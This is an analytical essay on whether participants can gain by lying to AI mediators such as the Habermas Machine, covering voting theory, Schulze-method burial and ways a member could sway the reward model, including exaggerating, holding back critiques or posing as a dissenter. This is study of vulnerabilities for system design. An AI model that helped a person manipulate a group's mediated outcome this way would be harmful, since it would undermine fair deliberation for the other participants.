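Limits on the participants' actual preferences can help here too. Lederer studies procedures that must make honesty the best strategy only for voters whose utilities belong to a chosen set. In a group of five, one of his procedures adopts a draft for certain if at least four people rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. A voter has no reason to lie under this procedure if he prefers his favourite to his second choice at least as strongly as he prefers his second choice to his last.

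That condition fits a mediator badly. The mediator writes all its candidate statements to express the same common ground, so a participant may find two of them nearly interchangeable and the rest much worse. For such voters, Lederer proves that no strategy-proof procedure can be much more decisive than random dictatorship without giving some chance to a draft that everyone likes less than another. He also considers rules that, like the Schulze method, always adopt any alternative that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. Habermas Machine groups vote on four drafts, and with four or more alternatives, no such rule is strategy-proof for any set of utilities that meets minimal symmetry conditions.

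### Procedures that return several statements

A mediator might return a short list of statements instead of one. Whether a participant gains by lying then depends on how he compares lists. Duggan and Schwartz (2000) consider optimists, who judge a list by its best item, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. Their theorem applies when there are at least three candidate statements, the procedure treats all participants alike, and each statement can be the only one returned. Under these conditions, either some optimist or pessimist can gain by lying, or the list always includes every participant's favourite. A mediator can include every favourite by returning up to five statements to five people who disagree, but this only reports their positions back to them.

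A mediator could also rank all the candidate statements instead of choosing one. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) proves that returning a full ranking mostly does not leave more room for strategy-proof rules, even though a ranking carries more information than a single winner. Lederer compares the collective ranking with a participant's own using the Kemeny distance, which is the number of pairs of alternatives that the two rankings place in opposite order. In his model, participants prefer a collective ranking at a smaller distance from their own, and a rule is strategy-proof if nobody can reduce that distance by misreporting.

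Lederer uses an example of the size a mediator would meet to show that some familiar rules fail this test. Five people rank four alternatives as follows: abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that differs from the ballots on the fewest pairs in total, which is dabc. The person whose true ranking is bcda disagrees with this result on four of the six pairs. If she swaps her top two and submits cbda, the result becomes cdab, which she disagrees with on only three.

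His main theorem shows that the problem extends beyond the Kemeny rule. No rule can satisfy strategy-proofness, anonymity and unanimity together if there are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters, or if there are four alternatives and the number of voters is a multiple of four. Anonymity requires that the result not depend on who submitted which ranking, and unanimity requires that the result place x above y if everyone does. The paper's abstract describes the result as covering every case with at least four alternatives, but the proof does not extend to odd numbers of voters. Rules that satisfy all three conditions do exist for four alternatives and three or five voters.

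A group of five with four drafts is one of the exceptions, but a second result in the paper limits which rules it can use. A rule is majority-consistent if, whenever the pairwise majorities form a ranking without ties or cycles, it returns that ranking. The Kemeny rule and the Schulze ranking method are both majority-consistent. Lederer proved that no majority-consistent rule is strategy-proof for four alternatives and three or more voters. The strategy-proof rules for five people and four drafts must therefore sometimes depart from the majority ranking even when one exists.

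A computer did much of the proof. For a fixed number of voters and alternatives, there are finitely many combinations of ballots and finitely many rankings a rule could return for each. Whether a suitable rule exists can therefore be written as a logical formula, with a variable for each pairing of a ballot combination and a ranking. For two voters and five alternatives, the formula has 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that satisfy a formula, took less than a minute to establish that there are none, so no suitable rule exists. It did the same for four voters and four alternatives.

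Two short arguments extend these cases to more alternatives and larger groups. A rule that worked for more alternatives would also work for fewer, because one could add the extra ones in a fixed order at the bottom of every ballot. A rule that worked for a larger group would also work for a smaller group whose size divides the larger one, because one could copy every ballot the same number of times. A written proof of the two-voter case fills more than 20 pages and applies strategy-proofness over 3,000 times, too many for a reader to check comfortably. Eberl and Lederer therefore also verified the whole theorem in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof against a small set of logical rules.

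The result is a little weaker than the one for single winners, because it requires anonymity. If participants may have unequal influence, some strategy-proof and unanimous rules for rankings have no dictator. A designer is unlikely to want such a rule for a group of equals.

### How common, how easy and how large

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that a profitable lie exists for at least one combination of preferences, which may never occur. Later work puts a lower limit on how often such opportunities arise, assuming that every combination of rankings is equally likely. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proves that a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability when there are three alternatives, unless the rule is close to having a dictator or only two possible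 results.

An explicit formula comes from Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*. They consider rules that treat all alternatives alike, with n voters and q alternatives, where q is at least four. If ε is the distance between the rule and the nearest dictatorship, the probability that somebody can gain by lying is at least

10⁻⁴ ε² n⁻³ q⁻³⁰.

*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) drops the requirement that a rule treat all alternatives equally, which a mediator with any built-in bias between drafts would violate. It proves that, with three or more alternatives, the probability of manipulation is at least an inverse polynomial in the number of voters, the number of alternatives and 1/ε, where ε now measures the distance from the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate. This lower bound shrinks no faster than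 the inverse of some fixed power of those numbers.

For a small group, such limits are too low to be informative. With five voters, four drafts and ε at its maximum of 1, the formula from Isaksson and colleagues gives a probability of less than one in 10²⁴. The original theorem implies a higher limit. Five people can rank four drafts in 24⁵ ways, or about eight million, so if even one of those combinations allows a profitable lie, the probability is at least one in eight million. The quantitative theorems are more useful for large electorates, where the number of combinations grows exponentially and a single manipulable one would add almost nothing to the probability. None of them gives a figure for written opinions, because they assume that all rankings are equally likely, and it is unclear what it would mean for all paragraphs to be equally likely. Real groups also don't hold random preferences,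 so a particular group may have many more opportunities to lie profitably than the limit suggests, or none.

The same theorems are relevant to whether people can find a profitable lie. Some researchers had hoped to protect voting rules by making the calculation too hard for a computer. Isaksson and colleagues point out that computational difficulty cannot hide manipulation completely, because opportunities for it are too frequent. But someone who tries random lies until one works has to know what the others submitted, or at least see the result of each attempt, and a participant in a Habermas Machine session can do neither. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons why people may not tell a profitable lie, and a mediator that keeps input private leaves participants largely ignorant of which lies would work.

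How much a participant can gain by lying is a separate question from whether she can gain at all. For collective rankings, Lederer measures the gain with the incentive ratio, which is the number of pairs on which a participant agrees with the result when she lies, divided by the number when she is honest, in the worst case. In the example with five voters, the liar went from two pairs to three, a gain by a factor of 1.5. With 16 alternatives, the Kemeny rule's incentive ratio is between 104 and 120. Lederer also studies the Minimal Compromise rule, which orders alternatives by the worst place that any voter gives them. The impossibility theorem applies equally to this rule, but its incentive ratio with 16 alternatives is 14.

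## Misreporting a ranking of statements

When group members rank the drafts themselves, it is clear what counts as a lie. The Habermas Machine counts their ballots with the Schulze method, which is not strategy-proof for four drafts. The most effective lie against this method is burial, which means ranking a strong rival lower than one truly places it.

### How the Schulze method finds a winner

For any two drafts X and Y, the strength of the step from X to Y is the number of people who rank X above Y. Steps can form a chain, such as X to Z to Y, and a chain is as strong as its weakest step. X is better than Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X. A draft wins if no other draft is better than it.

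Finding the strongest chains takes little computation. For each draft Z and each ordered pair of other drafts, the algorithm checks whether a chain through Z is stronger than the best one found so far. Markus Schulze's *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) lists all 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 checks for an election with six candidates. Four drafts need 24 checks, and the 16 candidates in the Habermas Machine's simulated election need 3,360.

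Suppose five participants have these true preferences among three statements:

- P1: B, A, C
- P2: A, B, C
- P3: A, B, C
- P4: C, A, B
- P5: B, C, A

If everyone is honest, A beats both B and C by 3–2, and B beats C by 4–1. The step from A to each of the others has strength 3. Any chain back to A has strength at most 2, because it must end with a step from B or C to A, which only two people support, so A wins.

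P1 would rather have B. He already ranks B first, so he cannot help it by raising it further, but he can move A from second place to last and submit B, C, A. C now beats A by 3–2. Since A still beats B and B still beats C, the ballots form a majority cycle. The strongest chains are now as follows:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | – | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | – |

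The strongest chain from B to C has strength 4 and the strongest from C to B has strength 3, so C is eliminated. A and B tie because their chains to each other are equally strong. Schulze's original tie-break draws one ballot at random and adopts whichever tied statement that ballot ranks higher. Three ballots rank A above B and two rank B above A, so P1 has raised B's chance of winning from zero to 40 per cent. He takes no risk with these ballots, because C, his last choice, cannot win.

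If P4 anticipated the misreport, he could restore the honest result by misreporting too. His true ranking is C, A, B, but if he puts A first, A again beats both rivals and wins for certain, which he prefers to a lottery between A and B.

### Why the tie-break matters

With three statements and five strict rankings, every majority cycle ends in a tie, as it does in this example. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, because agreeing with all three would mean placing A above B, B above C and C above A. The three majorities therefore total at most ten votes across the five people, and each needs at least three. They must be either 3, 3 and 3, which gives a three-way tie, or 4, 3 and 3, which eliminates the statement that lost by 4–1 and leaves the other two tied.

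With four drafts, a cycle can have an outright winner. If two people rank the drafts ABCD and the other three submit BCDA, CDAB and DABC, D beats A by 3–2. But A beats B, B beats C, and C beats D by 4–1 each, which gives A a chain of strength 4 to D, so A wins.

Even so, a lone liar who wants to unseat an honest majority winner has to rely on the tie-break. Suppose that in a group of odd size, one draft, W, beats all the others on honest ballots, and one participant prefers A to W. He was never part of the majority for W over A, so his lie cannot break it. Any chain from A to W must end with a step to W from a draft that W beat on the honest ballots. A single ballot can at most turn a one-vote win for W into a one-vote defeat, so that last step has only a bare majority behind it. W's direct step to A is at least as strong, so the liar can force a tie between A and W but cannot make A win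 outright. In a group of even size he cannot force a tie either, because W's narrowest win is by two votes and his ballot can only turn that into a draw.

This argument does not apply when the honest ballots already contain a cycle. Ties are also hard to avoid in a small group. Arora, Eppstein and Huynh note in *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* that the Schulze method always yields a single winner if all the margins of victory differ. When five people rank four drafts, there are six pairs but only three possible margins (1, 3 and 5), so some margins must be equal.

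*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulated election and the members' vote but gives no rule for ties, so it is unclear which one the Habermas Machine used. P1's chance of success depends on that rule. A coin toss between A and B would give him a 50 per cent chance instead of 40. If the mediator chose whichever tied draft came first on its list, his lie would be certain to succeed when B came before A and would achieve nothing otherwise.

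Other users of the method break ties without random ballots. LiquidFeedback, a platform for online decisions, uses each proposal's creation time instead. The Liquid Democracy Journal explains that voters could not verify an electronic draw. SVVAMP, a software library for simulating elections, elects the tied candidate with the lowest number, because random ties make manipulation hard to define. For instance, if a lie turns a certain win for A into a three-way lottery, whether the liar has gained depends on how strongly he prefers one statement to another.

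A fixed order makes the result easy to check, but it favours some drafts over others. A mediator would have to take the order from something the participants cannot influence, such as a shuffle before the vote.

### The same ballots under Borda and instant runoff

Under the Borda rule, each ballot gives a statement one point for every statement ranked below it, so with three statements the scores are 2, 1 and 0. On honest ballots, A and B tie with 6 points each and C has 3. When P1 buries A below C, A loses a point and C gains one, so B wins by 6 points to 5. P1 is now certain to win, whereas the same lie gave him a 40 per cent chance under the Schulze method. Because every place on the ballot affects the scores, a voter can take points from a rival statement by moving one he does not want above it.

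Instant runoff eliminates the statement with the fewest first places, transfers each of its ballots to the next choice, and repeats until one statement has a majority. On the honest ballots, A and B have two first places each and C has one. C drops out, P4's ballot goes to A, and A wins 3–2. P1's burial changes nothing, because his ballot counts for B until the end and the count never reaches his lower rankings.

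Instant runoff has a different weakness, which is that people can gain by ranking their second choice first. Suppose nine people vote. Four rank the statements A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. B has the fewest first places and is eliminated, its two ballots go to C, and C wins 5–4. This is the worst result for the first four people. If two of them put B first, A has only two first places and is eliminated instead. Its two ballots go to B, which beats C 6–3, so the two who misreported get their second choice instead of their last. Even one of them misreporting alone could have improved the odds, since each statement would then have three first places and B would win unless the tie-break eliminated it.

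A voter who does this abandons his favourite to stop something worse, whereas P1 kept his favourite first and lied about a rival. With these nine voters, the Schulze method elects B on honest ballots, because B beats A by 5–4 and C by 6–3. The two people who had to lie to get B under instant runoff would have got it under Schulze by telling the truth.

### How hard it is to compute a lie

The hope that computational difficulty could protect voting rules goes back to a 1989 paper by John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick. They considered a voter who knows everyone else's ballot and wants a particular candidate to win. Often he can achieve this by putting that candidate first, then filling each further place with any candidate who can go there without stopping the first from winning. Under Borda, P1 would put B first, find that A in second place leaves a tie, and find that C in second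 place gives B the victory. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that this procedure works for several common rules, but also found a rule for which finding a successful ballot is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-hard problems whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The Schulze method is not protected by the computational difficulty of manipulation. In *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison Between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs*, Parkes and Xia (2012) proved that under ranked pairs, a rule that accepts pairwise majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle, it is NP-hard both to make a chosen candidate win and to stop one from winning. Under the Schulze method, a single voter can quickly compute a ballot that makes a chosen candidate win, if such a ballot exists, and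 a coalition can quickly compute ballots that block a candidate.

Earlier work left open whether a coalition could also quickly work out how to make its candidate win under the Schulze method. *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) showed that it could, with an efficient procedure for coalitions of any size, and noted that this may worry the rule's many supporters. *A Note on the Complexity of Manipulating Weighted Schulze Voting* (2018) extended the result to elections with any number of candidates where some votes count more than others.

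These results are somewhat at odds with the claim that the Habermas Machine's designers chose the Schulze method partly for its robustness to strategic voting. David Parkes, who wrote the comparison with Xia, also co-authored the Habermas Machine study. Robustness could mean that profitable lies are rare, which the complexity results do not address. If it means that such lies are hard to compute, ranked pairs has a better claim to robustness than Schulze. Parkes and Xia also point out that both rules protect against duplicate candidates.

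However, the difficulty of manipulating ranked pairs depends on how the rule handles ties, as *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* (Brill and Fischer, 2012) showed. In the original version, which treats all candidates alike, even finding the winner is computationally hard, and several of the known results on the difficulty of manipulation follow from that. Researchers more often study a version whose winner is easy to compute. *Schulze and ranked-pairs voting are fixed-parameter tractable to bribe, manipulate, and control* (Lavaee, Menton and Hemaspaandra, 2016) adds another limit. "Fixed-parameter tractable" means that the computation stays manageable as long as one quantity, here the number of candidates, is small.

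For a group of five with four drafts, the difficulty disappears under any of these rules. A participant who knew the other ballots could try every one of the 24 ways to rank four drafts. Even if he didn't know them exactly, an ordinary computer could run each of his possible ballots against every combination that the other four might submit. He could then pick the ballot with the best average result if he had some idea of how likely each combination was, but in a mediated group he does not.

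### What neural networks learned to do with limited information

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) tested how much a single manipulator can gain with only partial information about the other voters' preferences. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, in 26 sizes, to vote strategically in elections with three to six candidates and 5, 6, 10, 11, 20 or 21 voters. All the other voters voted honestly.

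Each network received the manipulator's own valuation of the candidates and one of six kinds of information about the honest ballots:

- how many first places each candidate had;
- the order of the candidates by first places;
- the margin between every pair;
- who beat whom in each pair, without the margins;
- the order of the margins by size;
- who would win if everyone were honest.

The network then assigned a probability to every possible ballot (720 with six candidates), including the honest one, and submitted the one with the highest probability. The researchers had trained the network on elections for which they had already computed the best ballots.

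The researchers measured success by the average of

(u(lie) − u(honest)) / (u(best) − u(worst)),

where u(lie) and u(honest) are the manipulator's expected values for the result of the submitted ballot and the honest one, and u(best) and u(worst) are his values for his favourite and least favourite candidates. Ties went to an even-chance lottery. If P1 values B at 1, A at 0.5 and C at 0, burying A under the Schulze method raises his expected value from 0.5 to 0.75, a gain of 0.25. The average can be negative, because a network that misjudges the others may end up worse off than an honest voter. As a benchmark, the researchers also computed the gain of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot.

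The preferences came from three models. The uniform model draws each voter's value for each candidate at random. The spatial model places voters and candidates on a plane, and voters prefer candidates close to them. The Mallows model generates rankings that cluster around a common order. Gains were highest in the uniform model and lowest in the spatial one.

| Rule | How it chooses | How it fared |
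|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | Highly manipulable, even from first-place counts alone |
| Borda | Most points by position | Highly manipulable, and small networks learned how |
| Black's | The candidate who beats all others, or the Borda winner if there is none | Manipulable, apparently because of its use of Borda |
| Instant runoff | Eliminates the candidate with fewest first places | Large gains for the ideal manipulator, but small ones with limited information |
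| Nanson | Repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores | Manipulable in the uniform and Mallows models, but not in the spatial one |
| Minimax | The candidate whose worst defeat is smallest | Among the two most resistant overall; no gain in the spatial model |
| Split Cycle | Ignores the weakest majorities in every cycle, then elects whoever is undefeated | Among the two most resistant overall; no gain in the spatial model |
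| Stable Voting | Chooses among Split Cycle winners by a further series of comparisons | Barely manipulable with 11 voters, more so with 10 |

The most useful information was which candidate won each head-to-head contest. In the uniform and Mallows models, sufficiently large networks learned to gain from this alone under all eight rules, though the gains varied greatly. Adding the margins of victory helped substantially only against Borda and Black's. First-place counts were of little use with six candidates, except under Plurality. Knowing only who would win an honest vote gave networks 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's gain under instant runoff, but led to losses or almost no gain under Minimax and Split Cycle.

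The results also weaken the case for relying on computational hardness to prevent manipulation. Manipulating Nanson's rule to elect a chosen candidate is NP-hard when the number of candidates has no fixed limit, but networks learned to gain from manipulating the rule in elections with at most six candidates. With more candidates, the ideal manipulator gained more from lying, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that gain.

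The Schulze method was not among the eight rules tested. Holliday and colleagues describe it as a refinement of Split Cycle, meaning that every Schulze winner is also a Split Cycle winner. With three drafts and an odd number of voters, the Schulze method, Split Cycle and Minimax all choose the same winners, so the low gains from manipulating Split Cycle and Minimax apply to the Schulze method too. With four drafts, the three methods may choose different winners. Stable Voting, another refinement of Split Cycle, proved easier to manipulate than Split Cycle when the number of voters was even, because it leaves fewer ties. The Schulze method is therefore probably among the more resistant rules for groups of five.

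The spatial model may be the closest of the three to a mediated group, since people's views on a question such as compulsory voting tend to follow a few lines of disagreement. That would help a mediator that uses a rule like Split Cycle. But the spatial model places candidates at random, whereas a mediator writes its drafts to suit the group. The drafts may be so close together that members' rankings of them look more like those in the uniform model.

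### What a participant knows about the other rankings

A Habermas Machine session keeps participants apart, so P1 doesn't know how the others have ranked the drafts and can't be sure that burying A won't backfire. Suppose that P2 and P5 had both ranked C above B. On honest ballots, A would still beat each of its rivals by 3–2, so someone who knew only A's results couldn't tell the difference. But if P1 then buried A, his last choice, C, would beat both of the others and win.

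With three statements, one can work out all the cases. The other four participants can rank the statements in 6⁴ = 1,296 ways. If a random ballot breaks ties, moving A from second place to last makes no difference to P1 in 1,062 of them. The remaining cases divide as follows, depending on what he knows about the honest result:

| What P1 knows | Burial helps | Burial harms | Depends on how much he prefers B to A and A to C |
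|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 162 | 48 |
| A would win | 12 | 84 | 48 |
| A would beat B and C, and B would beat C | 12 | 6 | 48 |

If all the combinations are equally likely and P1 likes A halfway between B and C, burial gives him a worse outcome on average when he knows nothing or knows only that A would win. It gives him a better outcome on average once he also knows that B would beat C. The networks showed the same pattern against Minimax and Split Cycle, where knowing who would win under honest voting was almost no help, but knowing all the pairwise results was enough for them to gain by misreporting.

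A participant learns something about the others' opinions during a session. The generative model writes the drafts from everyone's opinions, so if all four oppose compulsion, most of the group probably does too. Before he ranks the revised drafts, he also sees which initial draft won, though that vote was on different drafts. Tessler and colleagues had each group discuss three questions in about an hour, so an attentive participant could also form an impression of the others' politics from one question to the next. He still doesn't know how the group would vote on each pair of drafts.

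He could ask a chatbot to estimate it. Holliday and colleagues mention that people might use a neural network to help them manipulate an election, and a language model that has seen the question and the drafts could guess how people with typical views would rank them. Unlike such a model, their own networks trained on large numbers of elections drawn from the same distribution as the test and received accurate information about each one. A guess based on four drafts would be less reliable, and the table above gives an idea of how much worse off a wrong guess about B and C would leave him.

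A designer can easily remove this protection. A mediator that publishes the pairwise results after each vote, as some online elections do, gives participants nearly all the information they need to manipulate the next vote on similar drafts. Two members who share their rankings before voting also each remove much of their own uncertainty. The display of predicted rankings that Tessler and colleagues propose would not cause this problem if each person saw only their own. If it showed the whole group's predicted rankings, anyone could add them up and see which draft would beat which.

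## Misstating an opinion or a critique

A participant's text serves as his ballot in the simulated election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers how much each person would support each statement, while other systems ask people directly. A participant can change his predicted ranking only by writing something different.

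### How a changed text changes the result

A member who changes his text can alter which drafts the mediator writes and how the reward model ranks them on his behalf. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the predecessor of the Habermas Machine, in which a generative model also wrote the drafts and a reward model ranked them. If one member rewrites his opinion, the drafts may change for everybody. But once the drafts exist, his text affects only his own predicted ranking, because the reward model processes each opinion separately.

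An experiment on the predecessor shows that the statements respond to individual opinions. The researchers left out one or two of a group's five opinions when generating a statement, without telling the participants, then asked all five people to rate it. Those whose opinions the model had not seen agreed with the statement less than the others did, by an average of 0.47 points on a seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated its quality about the same, so they agreed less because the statement represented them less well. This difference measures how much a participant gains when the model sees his opinion at all, and he could gain more or less than that by lying.

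The predicted scores also affect how often a whole group agrees. In groups whose members disagreed at the outset, a single draft won at least mild agreement from everyone in 31.9 per cent of rounds. When the system wrote 16 drafts and used the predicted scores to choose one, the share rose to 40.8 per cent.

A member who misstates his opinion can shift the drafts in his favour, but he also changes his predicted ranking, which can hurt him. Suppose a man wants modest compulsion and fears that every draft will oppose compulsion, so he writes as if he wanted heavy fines. More of the drafts then favour compulsion, as he hoped. But if the other four members are evenly split between a draft with modest compulsion and one with heavy fines, his predicted ranking gives heavy fines the 3–2 majority that the modest draft would have had if he had been honest. He can correct this in the members' own vote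 only if a modest draft is among the four that reach it.

### Average, lowest score and majority

The predecessor combined the predicted scores with a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual scores into a single score for the group. Bakker and colleagues used a family of such functions:

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

u₁ to uₙ are the participants' predicted scores for one statement, and α determines how much the formula favours the least satisfied participants. If α is 0, W is the average. W approaches the nth root of the product of the scores as α approaches 1, and the lowest score as α grows without limit.

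Suppose three people would give two statements, S and T, these scores from 1 to 7:

| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 4 | 5 |
| P2 | 6 | 5 |
| P3 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 5.33 | 5 |
| Product | 144 | 125 |
| Lowest score | 4 | 5 |
| People who prefer it | 2 | 1 |

P1 prefers T, but S has the higher average. If he writes so harshly that his predicted score for S falls to 1, the average for S drops to 4.33 and T wins. Any score below 3 would be enough. With the product, a smaller lie works, because a 3 from P1 already brings S down to 108, below T's product.

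If the lowest score decides, T wins when everyone is honest, and only P2 has a reason to lie. If he falsely scores T at 3, S wins by 4 to 3. P1 can respond by falsely scoring S at 2, and P2 can then lower his score for T to 1. If P1 also lowers his score for S to 1, the statements tie. Because the rule favours whoever appears most dissatisfied, both sides have a reason to exaggerate.

If the majority of rankings decides, S wins 2–1. P1's preference for T counts as one full vote, no matter how harsh P1's language is.

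The scale from 1 to 7 limits how far P1 can exaggerate, but the reward model's actual scores had no fixed limits. Bakker and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of statements rated by the same person, and this training determines only the differences between that person's scores. A model that added two points to all of P1's scores would fit the training data equally well. The added points would not change which statement has the highest average, but they could change whose score is the lowest. The researchers assumed, for simplicity, that scores were comparable between people.

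The researchers also tested the average, the product and the lowest score with real groups, and found no reliable difference in how much people agreed with the chosen statements. Only one comparison showed a difference beyond chance. Unexpectedly, statements chosen by the average satisfied the least satisfied member more than statements chosen to satisfy that member. The researchers suggest that choosing by the average already helps dissenters. If groups are about equally satisfied under all these functions, a designer can choose the one that best resists exaggeration with little loss of satisfaction. However, the participants had no evident reason to exaggerate, so the test does not show how the functions compare when people do.

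Tessler and colleagues preferred rankings for the Habermas Machine, partly because they consider it questionable to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

### What rankings leave open

A participant can still gain by misstating how he ranks a rival to his favourite option. Suppose he prefers modest compulsion, then a publicity campaign, then no change in the law. If he writes that a campaign would waste money and that he would rather leave the law alone, the reward model may rank no change above the campaign. This tactic is burial, carried out through a written opinion instead of a ballot. The Schulze method cannot correct for it, because the predicted ranking looks like that of a sincere person who dislikes campaigns. It is harder than burial on a real ballot, though, because he has to guess which rival to attack before any drafts exist.

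Exaggeration can still influence the drafts, because the voting rule doesn't control how strongly the generative model reacts to a harsh paragraph. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a framework for assessing how democratic such systems are, describes the Habermas Machine's robustness as "not fully tested" and suggests that someone who pretends to hold a very extreme opinion might influence the model more than others do.

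Writing style may also matter, even when the position stays the same. Bakker and colleagues warn that more confident or authoritative writers may have more influence on the statement. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that the length and rhetorical style of other agents' arguments strongly affected the decisions of a language model acting as someone's representative. Those tasks had objectively right answers and the model was not drafting a common position, so the result is only indirect evidence about mediators. If a mediator reacts the same way, a participant could gain influence by padding his opinion to the word limit, without saying anything false.

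### The weight of dissent

Tessler and colleagues measured how much influence majorities and minorities had on the Habermas Machine's statements. They used a text encoder, a model that represents a text as a list of numbers, to place every opinion and group statement on a line between the two answers to the question. The correlation between an opinion's place on this line and its author's own rating of the question was 0.64, so the measure captures people's positions only roughly. Ninety-six per cent of the group statements fell within the range of the group's opinions.

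In the first statements, the minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29, matching the minority's average share of the group (29 per cent). On this measure, the first statement behaves roughly like an average of the opinions. If this also holds when someone exaggerates, a participant in a group of five who moves his written opinion five steps along the line moves the statement about one step. He would have the same reason to exaggerate as a person whose rating goes into an average.

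After the critique round, the minority's weight rose to 0.36. A minority member then had about 1.24 times a proportional share of influence (0.36 / 0.29) and a majority member about 0.90 times (0.64 / 0.71), so a minority member had about 38 per cent more influence than a majority member. This estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 5 to 77 per cent at two standard errors either way.

This gives some members of the majority a reason to pose as dissenters. Someone who opposes compulsory voting but wants a milder statement than his allies do might get one by writing as a supporter. This is inferred from the weights, which describe people who really were in the minority. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the objectors. If so, the extra influence comes from objecting, whichever side the objector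 is on. A participant who writes that he is happy with the draft gives the model no reason to change it, so even someone nearly satisfied may do better to sound displeased.

If a participant poses as a dissenter, the reward model may predict a ranking for him that supports the other side. In a group split 4–1, a member of the majority who does this still leaves his side with a predicted majority of 3–2. In a group split 3–2, he gives the other side the predicted majority. The pose is therefore safer when his side can lose a vote and keep its majority, but he often can't know whether it can.

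Misstatement is also less useful to someone who mainly wants to change what the others think. In the main experiments, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The revised text gave the minority extra weight, but people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Other mediators may treat dissent differently. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time on tariff policy and on how AI changes people's lives. Every model tested was worse at representing people who said they held a minority view than at representing everyone else. With such a mediator, a dissenter might do better to present his view as a variant of the common one. The two results are compatible because one concerns groups of about five with a critique round and the other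 concerns summaries of a thousand opinions.

### Holding back an objection

Critiques are likely to affect the final result. In the main experiments, participants preferred the winning revised statement to the winning initial one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. In a separate test by Tessler and colleagues, 245 people in 50 groups wrote critiques and then ranked revised statements, some of which the mediator had written without seeing the critiques. The groups gave higher ranks to the statements that used the critiques, so participants did not prefer revised statements only because they came last.

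A participant writes his critique after seeing a draft that reflects the others' opinions. Suppose positions run from 0 for no compulsion to 10 for heavy fines, and the draft is exactly the average of five opinions. A participant who wrote a 7 and reads a draft at 3 can work out that the other four average 2, since (5 × 3 − 7) / 4 = 2. If he wants the statement at 4 and the others don't change their positions, he would have to claim a position of 12, so he knows to exaggerate as much as the scale allows. A real draft reveals less, because it can contain ideas that nobody supplied and has been through a vote. But it usually shows which way the group leans, and he can see exactly which text he has to attack.

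He may therefore prefer to save an objection for the critique round. If he attacks the publicity campaign in his opinion, the model may replace it with another compromise that he likes even less. If he waits, he can see whether the campaign appears and object only if it does. Because the study allowed only one revision, nobody else can answer his objection in writing; they can only vote on the resulting texts.

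Waiting to object also has disadvantages. The mediator uses the original opinions again when it revises the statement, so an objection made at the start counts in both rounds. An objection made later may change very little, because the revision builds on the statement that won the first round. In the published session on compulsory voting, the revised drafts changed only minor details. If several members hold back, the first draft will be based on opinions that omit their strongest objections, and one revision may not be enough to fix it.

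More rounds would not necessarily solve this. *Democratic AI is Possible* suggests that repeated critique could mitigate adversarial behaviour, because participants can challenge and refine statements. This works if a lie visibly distorts the draft. But the other participants never see the liar's opinion, and each new round gives the liar more information and another chance to write something false. As long as everyone knows which round is the last, the critiques in that round will go unanswered.

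*Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) studies lying over several rounds in a simpler setting, voting. A voting centre asks people one question at a time about which of two candidates they prefer, and stops when it has enough answers to determine the winner under the Borda rule. After each answer, it announces which candidates can still win. A voter whose favourite can no longer win may then falsely claim to prefer a tolerable candidate to that favourite, to keep a worse one from winning.

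The researchers wrote an algorithm that finds such lies by looking for an answer that, given what the voter knows, could improve the result for him and could not make it worse. He cannot take back earlier answers, and the centre can disqualify him if he contradicts them. In tests on four real-world data sets, opportunities to manipulate were rare and had little effect on the result. Manipulation fell further when the centre avoided questions that gave the voter a reason to lie for as long as it could, but it then had to ask more questions.

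These reassuring results may not carry over to a mediator. The voters in that study had to be consistent, so each answer ruled out some later lies. A participant whose critique contradicts his opinion can say that the draft changed his mind, and a mediator that penalised him for it would also penalise people who really had reconsidered. The simulated voters also lied only when they could not lose by it, whereas real participants may take risks. But real participants know much less than those voters did, since they cannot tell from a draft which statements can still win.

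### When the reward model misreads a text

The reward model's errors make lies less predictable. It learned from people who wrote an opinion and then judged statements, so it gives a liar the ranking it predicts for someone who sincerely holds the opinion he wrote. If he attacks the publicity campaign so that the model will rank it last, the model may instead rank his own favourite last, as it would for someone who opposes all government action on turnout, and he would not find out.

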